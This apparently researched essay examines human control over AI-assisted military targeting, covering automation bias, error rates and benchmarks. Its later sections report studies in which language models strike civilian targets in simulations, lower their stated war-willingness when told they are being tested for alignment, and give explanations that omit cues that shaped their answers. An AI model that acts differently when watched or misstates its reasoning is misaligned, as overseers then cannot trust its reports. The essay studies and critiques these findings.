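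The law leans towards accepting the divided arrangement, since it lets several people share the planning and deciding. But the duty to cancel means little unless someone is assigned to check the building again on the night. Otherwise the check may be missed because the board expects the major to do it and the major thinks the board already has.

### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Wood argues that some definitions of meaningful human control are implicit bans on weapons that run unsupervised, because they require a person who can oversee the weapon throughout. Under other definitions, limits that a commander sets before launch are enough. Two governments can therefore endorse the phrase but disagree about whether a particular weapon is acceptable. Liu and Xu note that the term is not part of existing humanitarian law and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

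Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the UN group's chair raised the same disagreement, asking delegates whether the law always requires direct oversight while a system selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise control earlier. Türkiye's statement in September 2026 shows that a state could join the consensus while holding firmly to the second answer.

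A vague standard can still be usable. "Feasible" and "excessive" are vague, yet armed forces train officers to apply them and courts have ruled on them. A vague standard can also settle clear cases, such as that of the major who knows nothing and approves in twenty seconds. But "meaningful" and "appropriate" have no comparable body of rulings behind them. Bode argues that practice fills this gap. Since the 1960s, designers of air defence systems have automated more and more of the work, often leaving operators only a couple of seconds to authorise or stop an engagement. States came to accept this as sufficient control without openly deciding that it was. In the same way, whatever officers usually do when they approve computer-generated targets could easily come to be accepted as appropriate.

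In January 2026 NATO released a study that tries to make the idea more workable, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), by a research group of its Science and Technology Organization. Its introduction breaks control down by three questions:

- **When?** People can exercise control in real time or beforehand.
- **By whom?** One person can hold it, or several can share it.
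- **Over what?** Control can be direct or indirect.

On this scheme the major's click is real-time control by one person, and the board's work on Monday is prior control by several.

The NATO study found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary but differing views on what it involves in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. Its main conclusion is that control is part of a complex "socio-technical system" of people, software and organisation, rather than a simple attribute, and that armed forces have to work at it throughout a system's life. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) adds that the study offers 17 possible methods, including technical design practices, measures of situational awareness and organisational training. A "holistic bowtie model" shows how methods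 at different levels affect one another, from the human-machine pair up to the organisation and society.

For the major, this widens the inquiry to include who trained her, who tested the casualty estimate and who decided how many proposals she would face in a shift. That is more useful than studying the log alone, but it does not remove the vagueness, because a commander cannot tell just from a list of 17 methods how many of them are enough.

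### Control at the screen or command from above

Hepworth and colleagues think that control is the wrong ideal for armed forces. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it without the commander directing each unit. Constant supervision of a machine also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that made the machine attractive. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, a term the researcher Kate Devitt had used in 2023 in a somewhat different sense. The machine acts like a subordinate within the commander's intent, and the unit and its chain of command ensure accountability. They see no gap in responsibility, because people always made the decisions that led to the machine's deployment.

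They have a point about where to look. An inquiry that examined only the last operator would make the major a scapegoat and miss the people who assigned her forty approvals in one night.

The paper's illustration shows where the proposal becomes risky. In a fictional battle, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves this when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery. The paper presents the episode as mission command working much as it would between humans.

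For an ambulance this is sensible, since waiting in a radio dead zone might have killed the patient. In an attack, the greater danger lies in going ahead. A commander who learns afterwards that a strike exceeded the agreed limit is too late to protect the people in the building. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, does not apply to machines as it does to people. A superior can also question and discipline a lieutenant who oversteps, which gives the lieutenant a reason to be careful. So a system that recommends or carries out attacks needs limits that hold when the link fails, and the attack should stop if headquarters does not respond.

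In its *Statement on Box V* (2026) to the UN expert group, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots insisted that chains of command must always be human, and that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapons themselves. A chain of command can be made up entirely of responsible people, none of whom has judged whether a particular building should be attacked. For example, the commander may set the intent, the staff may trust the AI's ranking of targets, and the major may trust the staff. The chain of command determines who sets the limits, but someone still has to establish that each attack falls within them.

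### What if the machine spares more civilians?

The last objection is that results should come first. The rules on attack exist largely to protect civilians. If a process run mostly by software kills fewer of them, insisting on a human who does worse sacrifices people for a principle. The baker has no obvious reason to care whether a major or an AI model decided to spare the shop. Heijnen (2024), in the collection *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, expects AI to make military operations substantially less risky and more precise. Russia told the September 2026 meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm and gave this as a reason against new restrictions, an argument that could be right whatever Russia's motives for making it.

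How much damage it does depends on what the human is there for. Bode lists several proposed purposes: correcting the system's errors, acting as a fail-safe, slowing decisions down, keeping someone accountable, and protecting human dignity. The first two depend on results, so experiments on how often people catch a machine's errors are directly relevant to them. If the major catches nothing in twenty seconds, her approval protects nobody, and her superiors should either give her the means to check or stop describing her as a safeguard. But someone who values accountability or dignity can accept that the software makes fewer mistakes and still want a person to answer for each death.

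Showing that software makes fewer mistakes than an unaided staff is a good reason to use the software. But even on its own terms, the argument for removing the major depends on a different comparison, between the software alone and the software together with a major who has read the file.

The count of mistaken strikes also has to cover the whole campaign. Suppose a staff working by hand carries out 100 strikes a month and hits the wrong building in six of them. Software then cuts the error rate from 6% to 3%, and the commander uses the time saved to carry out 300 strikes a month. The number of wrong buildings hit rises to nine, even though the error rate has halved.

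Someone must also decide what counts as a mistake. If a program labels the men in a house as fighters, and staff later use the same labels to count civilian deaths, the results will look good no matter how many labels were wrong. Proportionality is even harder to assess, because a judgement about it can only be checked against other people's judgement.

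## Why do more complex tasks make a system's output harder to check?

To check an output, a person needs other evidence that would look different if the output were wrong. If a program marks trucks in drone video, a person can check the marks against the video. If a program recommends bombing a warehouse at three in the morning, it is much less clear what evidence a person could check the recommendation against, or whether anyone could get it by then.

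An answer is harder to check when it depends on many facts at once or on things that no sensor records. A task can take a lot of computing and still be easy to check. A program that finds one truck in a thousand hours of video saves an analyst months of work, and the analyst can confirm the find by watching a ten-second clip.

### From spotting a truck to proposing a strike

| Task | What would show the output to be wrong | Can the user see it in time? | Legal judgement it touches |
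|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a vehicle | The image shows a shed or a shadow | Usually, within seconds | Verification of the target |
| Identifying its type | A sharper image or a second sensor | Often, if the analyst knows the vehicles | Whether the object is a military objective |
| Inferring that a person belongs to an armed group | Independent evidence of who the person is and what he does | Rarely | Distinction and the presumption of civilian status |
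| Predicting civilian harm | Faulty inputs before the attack, a count of the dead after it | Some of the inputs, but not the outcome | Proportionality and precautions |
| Recommending a course of action | A false premise, a better alternative or a badly chosen aim | Only by redoing part of the planning | All of the above |

Even in vehicle detection, missed vehicles are hard to catch. The analyst can easily dismiss a false alarm because the program marks where the truck should be, but there is no mark to check when the program misses a truck.

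Membership of an armed group isn't visible in a picture, so a program infers it from traces such as phone calls, journeys and contacts. An analyst who rechecks those traces will find the same pattern whether the person is a fighter or a fighter's cousin, and better evidence may take weeks to collect. The result also depends on how developers define membership. If they trained the program on a list of "members" that included cooks and drivers, it will flag cooks and drivers, some of whom may legally be civilians. Checking the program's output against that list would not reveal the problem.

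Predictions of civilian harm are hard to check for a different reason, which is that the result of a single strike can fit very different estimates. For the night attack on the warehouse, the estimate was 1.3 deaths with the bakers counted and 0.4 without them. If the deaths are independent, the bomb would kill nobody about 23% of the time with the bakers inside and 66% of the time without them, so a strike with no deaths is compatible with both estimates. Telling them apart takes many strikes and a reliable count of the dead after each one. If the commander calls off the attack, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

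The estimate also influences what planners think about. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon (2026) argues that decision-support systems leave the legal rules unchanged but reshape what planners can anticipate, compare and justify in advance. A planner whose program has no entry for the town's bread supply may never consider it. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) fears that over-reliance on such models will displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) describes AI as making the law of targeting more mechanical and objective. A number makes two strikes easier to compare, but the comparison is only as objective as the inputs, which the user may not see.

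A recommendation can be wrong even if all the program's facts are correct. To show that the recommendation is wrong, an officer may have to think of a better plan that isn't on the screen, such as bombing the trucks on an empty road.

### What gets in the way

A trained model produces its answer by arithmetic on millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for the answer from those numbers as they could from a written formula. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) concludes that models whose reasoning nobody can interrogate are ill-suited to military decision-making. That seems too broad for truck detection, where an analyst can check the output by looking for the truck, without knowing how the program works. Opacity matters much more when there is no independent way to check the output, because the reasoning is then the only thing to examine.

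Developers measure error rates against "ground truth", which means correct answers established independently. People can label images of trucks, but the "correct" answers about who belongs to an armed group usually come from earlier intelligence assessments, so a test measures how often the program agrees with those assessments. If the analysts were wrong about drivers, a program that repeats their mistake gets a high score.

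The data may also fit the battlefield badly. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a data set that captures every aspect of a military operating environment. War also changes how people behave. Families who flee a town may travel at night, in convoys, with new phone numbers, and a model trained on peacetime data may associate this behaviour with fighters. A casualty estimate based on last year's census will not count these families when they shelter in a school. According to the ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a system's design also carries over the biases of its developers and society, and the system's speed and opacity leave users less time to notice them.

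Some of the bad data will be deliberate. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists tampering with data and exploiting a system's weaknesses among the ways opponents can make it fail. An analyst might recognise a plywood launcher in a sharp photograph, but would find it harder to tell that a fighter has swapped phones with a shopkeeper, which puts the shopkeeper in danger.

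Systems can also change after testing. Many machine-learning models stay fixed until developers install an update, although Assaad and Dorsey call such models inherently dynamic. Others keep learning in use, so they are no longer the same programs that were tested. Learning in use can also create a feedback loop. If a system treats each strike an officer approved as a correct example, an officer who approves everything in twenty seconds trains it to treat all its proposals as correct.

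The same model can be put to a new purpose. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, an American system that began as a video-analysis tool and that operators later adapted for targeting. A good record at finding trucks is weak evidence of how well software chooses which ones to attack.

### When one program feeds another

Armed forces increasingly link these programs. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product made by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Separate models extract objects from the images and names or intentions from the text, and users can ask questions about the result in plain language.

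Suppose one program detects a truck, a second identifies its type, a third tracks it to the warehouse, a fourth links a phone to it, and a fifth connects that phone to a launch site. Each is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and a single error invalidates the conclusion. The chance that all five are right is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%, the same as for the five factual questions about the man in uniform. With 20 such steps, it falls to about 36%.

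Assuming that the programs fail independently can make the estimate too low or too high. If all five always failed on the same cases, such as in fog, the chain would be right 95% of the time. If their errors never coincided, it would be right 75% of the time. Shared failures therefore raise the chain's overall accuracy, but they make agreement between the programs less reassuring, because in fog all five are wrong together. The estimate is also too low if a later step catches an earlier mistake, and too high if one program's mistake makes the next more likely to fail.

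A screen that shows only the last program's score hides all of this. The identification program may have labelled the vehicle "military truck, 85%", but the tracking program may receive only the words "military truck" and record the identification as certain.

### Searching a whole population

Suppose that an armed force runs a classifier over the phone records of a million people, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are fighters. The classifier flags 90% of the fighters (its sensitivity) and 5% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Suppose also that these rates hold across the whole population and that someone could in principle establish who is a fighter.

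The classifier flags 18,000 fighters and misses 2,000. It also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 people who are not fighters. Only about 27% of the 67,000 people it flags are fighters.

A supplier could truthfully describe this classifier as almost 95% accurate, because it sorts 949,000 of the million people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. For nine in ten people on the list to be fighters, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

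If the same classifier were used in a camp where 80% of the people were fighters, nearly 99% of those it flagged would be fighters. So nobody can say how far to trust a flag without knowing roughly how common fighters are in the group searched, and in a war that figure is often a guess.

Reviewing all 67,000 people on the list, at an hour each, would take one analyst more than 33 years. If a second classifier had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first's, it would cut the list to 16,200 fighters and 2,450 others, so 87% of the people left would be fighters. But if it also relied on phone records, it would probably flag many of the same shopkeepers and cousins again, as would an analyst who had only those records.

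### What language models and agents change

Earlier programs returned a label or a score, while a language model can return a page of reasons for its recommendation. The model generates these reasons as it generates any other text, so they don't necessarily describe what produced the recommendation, even though they look like an explanation of it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' explanations omitted cues that had affected their answers. An officer who finds the reasons convincing knows that there is an argument for the strike, but not whether the strike is justified.

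A summary can also leave out the uncertainty in its source. Suppose an informant reports that a neighbour "thought the crates might be rockets", and the summary reads "source reports rockets in warehouse". The summary is fluent and nearly true, so an officer can discover the difference only by opening the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

An AI agent combines a language model with tools and works through a task in many steps. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a typical design. A coordinating agent splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each with access to part of the data. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. The system would also show operators the chain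 of evidence behind a threat assessment.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that final approval of this kind comes too late. An agent that combines battlefield data decides which sensors to consult, how to interpret an order, which sub-goals to pursue and what to take from its memory of earlier tasks. In one of Davidovic's examples, a radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a visual tracker gives 38, and the agent concludes that both are following the same vehicle. The agent may be right, but if it is wrong, it will have treated two vehicles as one long before an officer sees anything.

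Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police passed on the incriminating evidence but left out a video that proved an alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the mistake came from how the police selected the evidence. Davidovic therefore concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use language-model agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such use has gone.

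One objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that it takes too many steps too quickly, so the monitoring would itself need an AI system, and people would then be judging the monitor instead of the evidence. Another objection is that commanders have always relied on evidence that somebody else selected. The prosecutor example partly supports this objection, since prosecutors can ask what else the police have, and nobody concludes that they should stop using police files. Davidovic's conclusion is therefore strongest where an agent discards material without leaving a record or where nobody has time to look, and weaker where staff can still reach the original reports and reconstruct the few choices that determined the result.

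### How language models do on military decisions

Language models score well on tests of military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged about 95%. One question describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians, but the right answer only states the proportionality rule, so the model does not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

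GPT-4o did much worse when it had to act. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each run, one model played six fictional states over 14 turns. Each state chose up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall set the crises in three regions and counted strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations. He gave each of these targets a fixed death toll, averaged from three historical incidents.

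LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs and averaged 3.47 such strikes per run. GPT-4o did so in a third of its runs, with an average of 1.50, and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth, with an average of 0.90. Across all three models, the expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of region made little consistent difference.

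Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes made up little more than 1% of the possible total. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and no human players took the same test. Most importantly for checking, the menu named its targets openly, so an officer who received a recommendation to bomb a "refugee camp" could refuse it without understanding the model.

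Newer and larger models make fewer errors of that kind. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in early 2026 on 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945. The three leading commercial models made legally compliant recommendations in 85% to 92% of cases, compared with 31% to 39% for three small models that can run on a laptop. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The leading models' violations were subtler, such as misjudging proportionality when a scenario had several competing objectives. Three of the nine models also served as judges, using checklists written by military lawyers.

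Li and colleagues then replaced part of the intelligence with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. With 40% replaced, the best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 out of 1. The test did not include human staff, who might also have done badly. But the models tended to follow one version of events and ignore the conflict, so a reader of the recommendation would not have known that the sources disagreed.

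*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real staff work. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the American military. They gave 20 models the documents for ten fictional crises, and each model had to write the brief that defines the problem before a staff proposes any plan. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements that experts had listed. The best model met 62% of them. Across the main group of 16 models, the success rate was 58% for points that a single document stated outright, 49% for points that required combining several facts, and 33% for judgements that the writer had to infer.

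About six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief referred only to "willing regional partners". That phrase is not false, so a reader would find no error in it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human planners for comparison, so the results do not show that human planners would do better. They do suggest that someone who reads only the finished brief will miss much of what is wrong with it.

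A system that does well in a test may behave differently in use. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100, varying the chance of success, public support and expected costs. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average rating fell from about 21 to 7. The biggest influence on the ratings was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, and civilian deaths for 12 of them with it.

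Time pressure can also change how a system behaves. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a median escalation score of 175 when the game was open-ended and 900 when it had a deadline, on a scale where 725 meant an expanded nuclear campaign. Deciding whether to start or escalate a war is very different from choosing a warehouse, but the results still give a commander reason to ask whether a system was tested under conditions like those of the operation.

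### Do fewer errors make checking easier?

One could argue that the difficulty of checking a system's output will matter less as systems improve. Pilots trust an altimeter without measuring their altitude by hand, and a program that is nearly always right may deserve similar trust.

For some tasks, an officer can reasonably rely on a system's past record and examine only the doubtful cases. One example is a truck detector with a long record in the same season and terrain, tested against ground truth that people established independently. A more capable system can also make checking easier by pointing to the exact video frame or line of a report that supports its answer.

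The argument for trusting a system on its record is much weaker when the system judges whether someone belongs to an armed group or whether an attack is proportionate, because no comparable record exists. People trust altimeters because their readings have been compared with known heights. Nobody has a list of correct answers to whether an attack was excessive. If a model agrees with military lawyers 92% of the time, that doesn't establish that its answers are correct, or that it would agree as often with other lawyers or on other cases.

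Developers may also use improvements in accuracy to take on harder tasks. If the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, a chain of five steps is right about 95% of the time instead of 77%, but a chain of 50 steps is right only about 61% of the time. The remaining errors also become rarer and less obvious. An officer who reviews 40 proposals a night would meet two bad ones at an error rate of 5%, but only one every five nights at 0.5%, and that one is unlikely to be an obvious mistake such as a target labelled "refugee camp".

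It is also harder to check a report that something is absent than a report that it is present. If a program finds children behind the warehouse, it can give the time and place, and the officer can watch that part of the video. If it reports no children in a week of video, the officer can confirm that only by watching the whole week. Many of the important findings before an attack are of absence: no civilians inside, no hospital in range, no less harmful way to destroy the rockets. A better program will be right about these more often, but an officer with an hour to decide still has no quick way to tell when it is wrong.

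## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

Some machine errors are visible to anyone who looks, such as a report of no civilians at a warehouse when live video shows children behind it. Psychologists have studied how often people notice such errors for decades, but mostly outside the armed forces. The military evidence is thinner and consists of a few experiments, some trials the US Air Force ran and graded itself, and inquiries into a handful of disasters.

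### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an officer might see the children in the video but approve the strike anyway because the program reported no civilians. Automation bias can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An officer might, for instance, never open the video, assuming the program would have flagged any civilians.

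Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot was convinced that the assistant would endanger him and switched it off before it could help.

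A single decision is rarely enough to show either tendency. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation when no other evidence contradicts it is misinformed rather than biased, and the two problems need different remedies.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation whose accuracy was constantly high than with automation whose accuracy varied. Each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from Tesla, whose president tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He reported that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls.

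People may also lose the skills they need for the rare times when automation fails. Automation had made stalls so uncommon on Airbus aircraft that the crew of Air France Flight 447 had little experience of them. In 2009, ice disrupted the plane's speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew's own inputs stalled the plane. Many simultaneous alerts made it even harder for them to recognise what was happening.

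Some deference to a good system is rational. Suppose an officer judges correctly 80% of the time whether a building holds rockets, a program does so 99.5% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 20% of cases, and the program will be right in 98% of those. An officer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore always defer to the program, but will then never catch its errors. If the program were right only 70% of the time, the officer would be right in 63% of disagreements and should trust their own judgement.

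The officer can solve this problem only with evidence that distinguishes one disagreement from another, such as a live picture of a queue outside the bakery. A general instruction to be sceptical doesn't provide such evidence.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Respondents practised on five images with feedback, then judged ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds for each.

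After most answers, a "team member" offered an identification, and respondents could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct. In a control condition, respondents received no advice.

How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Respondents who got every practice image wrong switched more than 25% of the time,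 compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

These rates measure how often people changed their answers, whether they corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer, so the curve is better evidence about reliance than about bias. The task was also hard for the public. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

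The design doesn't recreate a highly reliable system either. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions that included it, even when the adviser was described as "extensively tested". So the experiment shows how people treat advice from a source that is new to them. It can't show how an officer's attention changes after six months with a program that has hardly ever failed.

### Cadets and civilians

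In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the image was enough to tell whether the advice was right.

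Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

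The cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, while the matched public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues reasonably call the cadets' behaviour better calibrated, but it also suggests that a supplier's unfounded claim of "extensive testing" might sway cadets more than civilians.

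The experiment's result on automation bias is more reliable than its result on algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice. The paper reports almost identical aversion rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and concludes that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That is hard to accept because the cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice, correct or not. Only about half of that advice was correct, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. They had identified 77% of the practice images correctly, so the count much more likely includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

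### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the cadets' advantage, though they say they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets weren't tested before their training began, so their advantage may have predated it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, while the public sample, drawn from nine countries, took it in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those the course director emailed, and they expected to use such systems in their careers, which may have made them try harder.

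One of the paper's results also counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that knowing about AI protects people from bad advice. Neither AI background nor practice score had a significant effect on errors once the statistical model accounted for whether someone was a cadet. Something about the cadets mattered, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). To find out whether training works, researchers would have to assign it at random to some serving officers and not others, then compare how many planted errors each group caught.

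A short survey leaves a lot out. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course, and nobody was tired, under fire or facing a backlog of forty proposals. The survey couldn't test errors of omission, because respondents could revise an answer only when advice arrived. It also measured bias only where people could check the advice against a picture. Officers can't use a picture to check whether someone belongs to an armed group or whether an attack is proportionate.

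Experience might teach officers when to distrust a system, but researchers have rarely tested this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned whether their decisions had been right. Only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. Officers may also get little such feedback, because after a strike on a building someone has to establish who was inside.

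### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this question outside the armed forces. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. It expresses each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same team found this pattern in 2024 in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses in that earlier analysis were in tasks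 that required a decision, while creative tasks showed gains. It also reports that the combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people and an AI together did worse than the AI alone. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In 100 cases, the AI would make 27 mistakes and the pair 31. If the people corrected six of the AI's mistakes, for example, they must also have changed ten of its right answers to wrong ones. They couldn't tell well enough when to override it.

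How people and AI work together may matter as much as how good each is. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked interactively with an AI model improved by 16 to 24 percentage points, and they gained even on problems the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave one-way advice, the human-AI teams gained nothing on the cases the AI got wrong. An officer who can question a system and test its assumptions is closer to the interactive arrangement, while one who can only approve or refuse is receiving one-way advice. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results where people and AI divided the work between them, although they treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

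These averages can't predict how a targeting staff would perform. Results varied greatly between experiments, and few researchers had measured the AI alone. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers. Still, the same shortfall appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, so it is unwise to assume that adding a person to a good system will improve its decisions.

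### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has been testing AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series of experiments in Las Vegas. In the second, in summer 2025, software teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes.

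Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and Claude described the errors as subtle. The War Zone reports his example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. A reviewer would have to check the weather to notice the error.

The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and mentions one case in which 70% of recommendations were valid. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also had faults. Henley adds that two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to check 6,000 solutions.

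In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel planned responses to problems such as protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool reached 97%, and the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

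The Air Force itself judged the plans, and the comparison is between the best of several tools and the people's overall result. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read them. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

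Even allowing for all this, the tools are certainly faster, and they may well write better plans for unfamiliar problems. That makes the reviewer's job harder, because someone whose own plans fail half the time has to find the 3% of the machine's plans that fail. Reviewers may still manage this, since spotting a flaw can be easier than writing a plan, but Henley's reports give no figure for how many flawed plans the operators caught.

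Accounts of two later experiments also give no error rates. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley reports that a captain in a 2026 experiment combining several tools said his team could finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had previously taken. The team had used the time it saved to do more tasks. Officials quoted in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* say the next experiment showed how AI can free operators' mental capacity.

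### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have used highly automated systems for decades, and their accidents show what can happen when lives are at risk. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed.

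According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover models from around the world. The symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after the classification. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had little outside information to check the screen against. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

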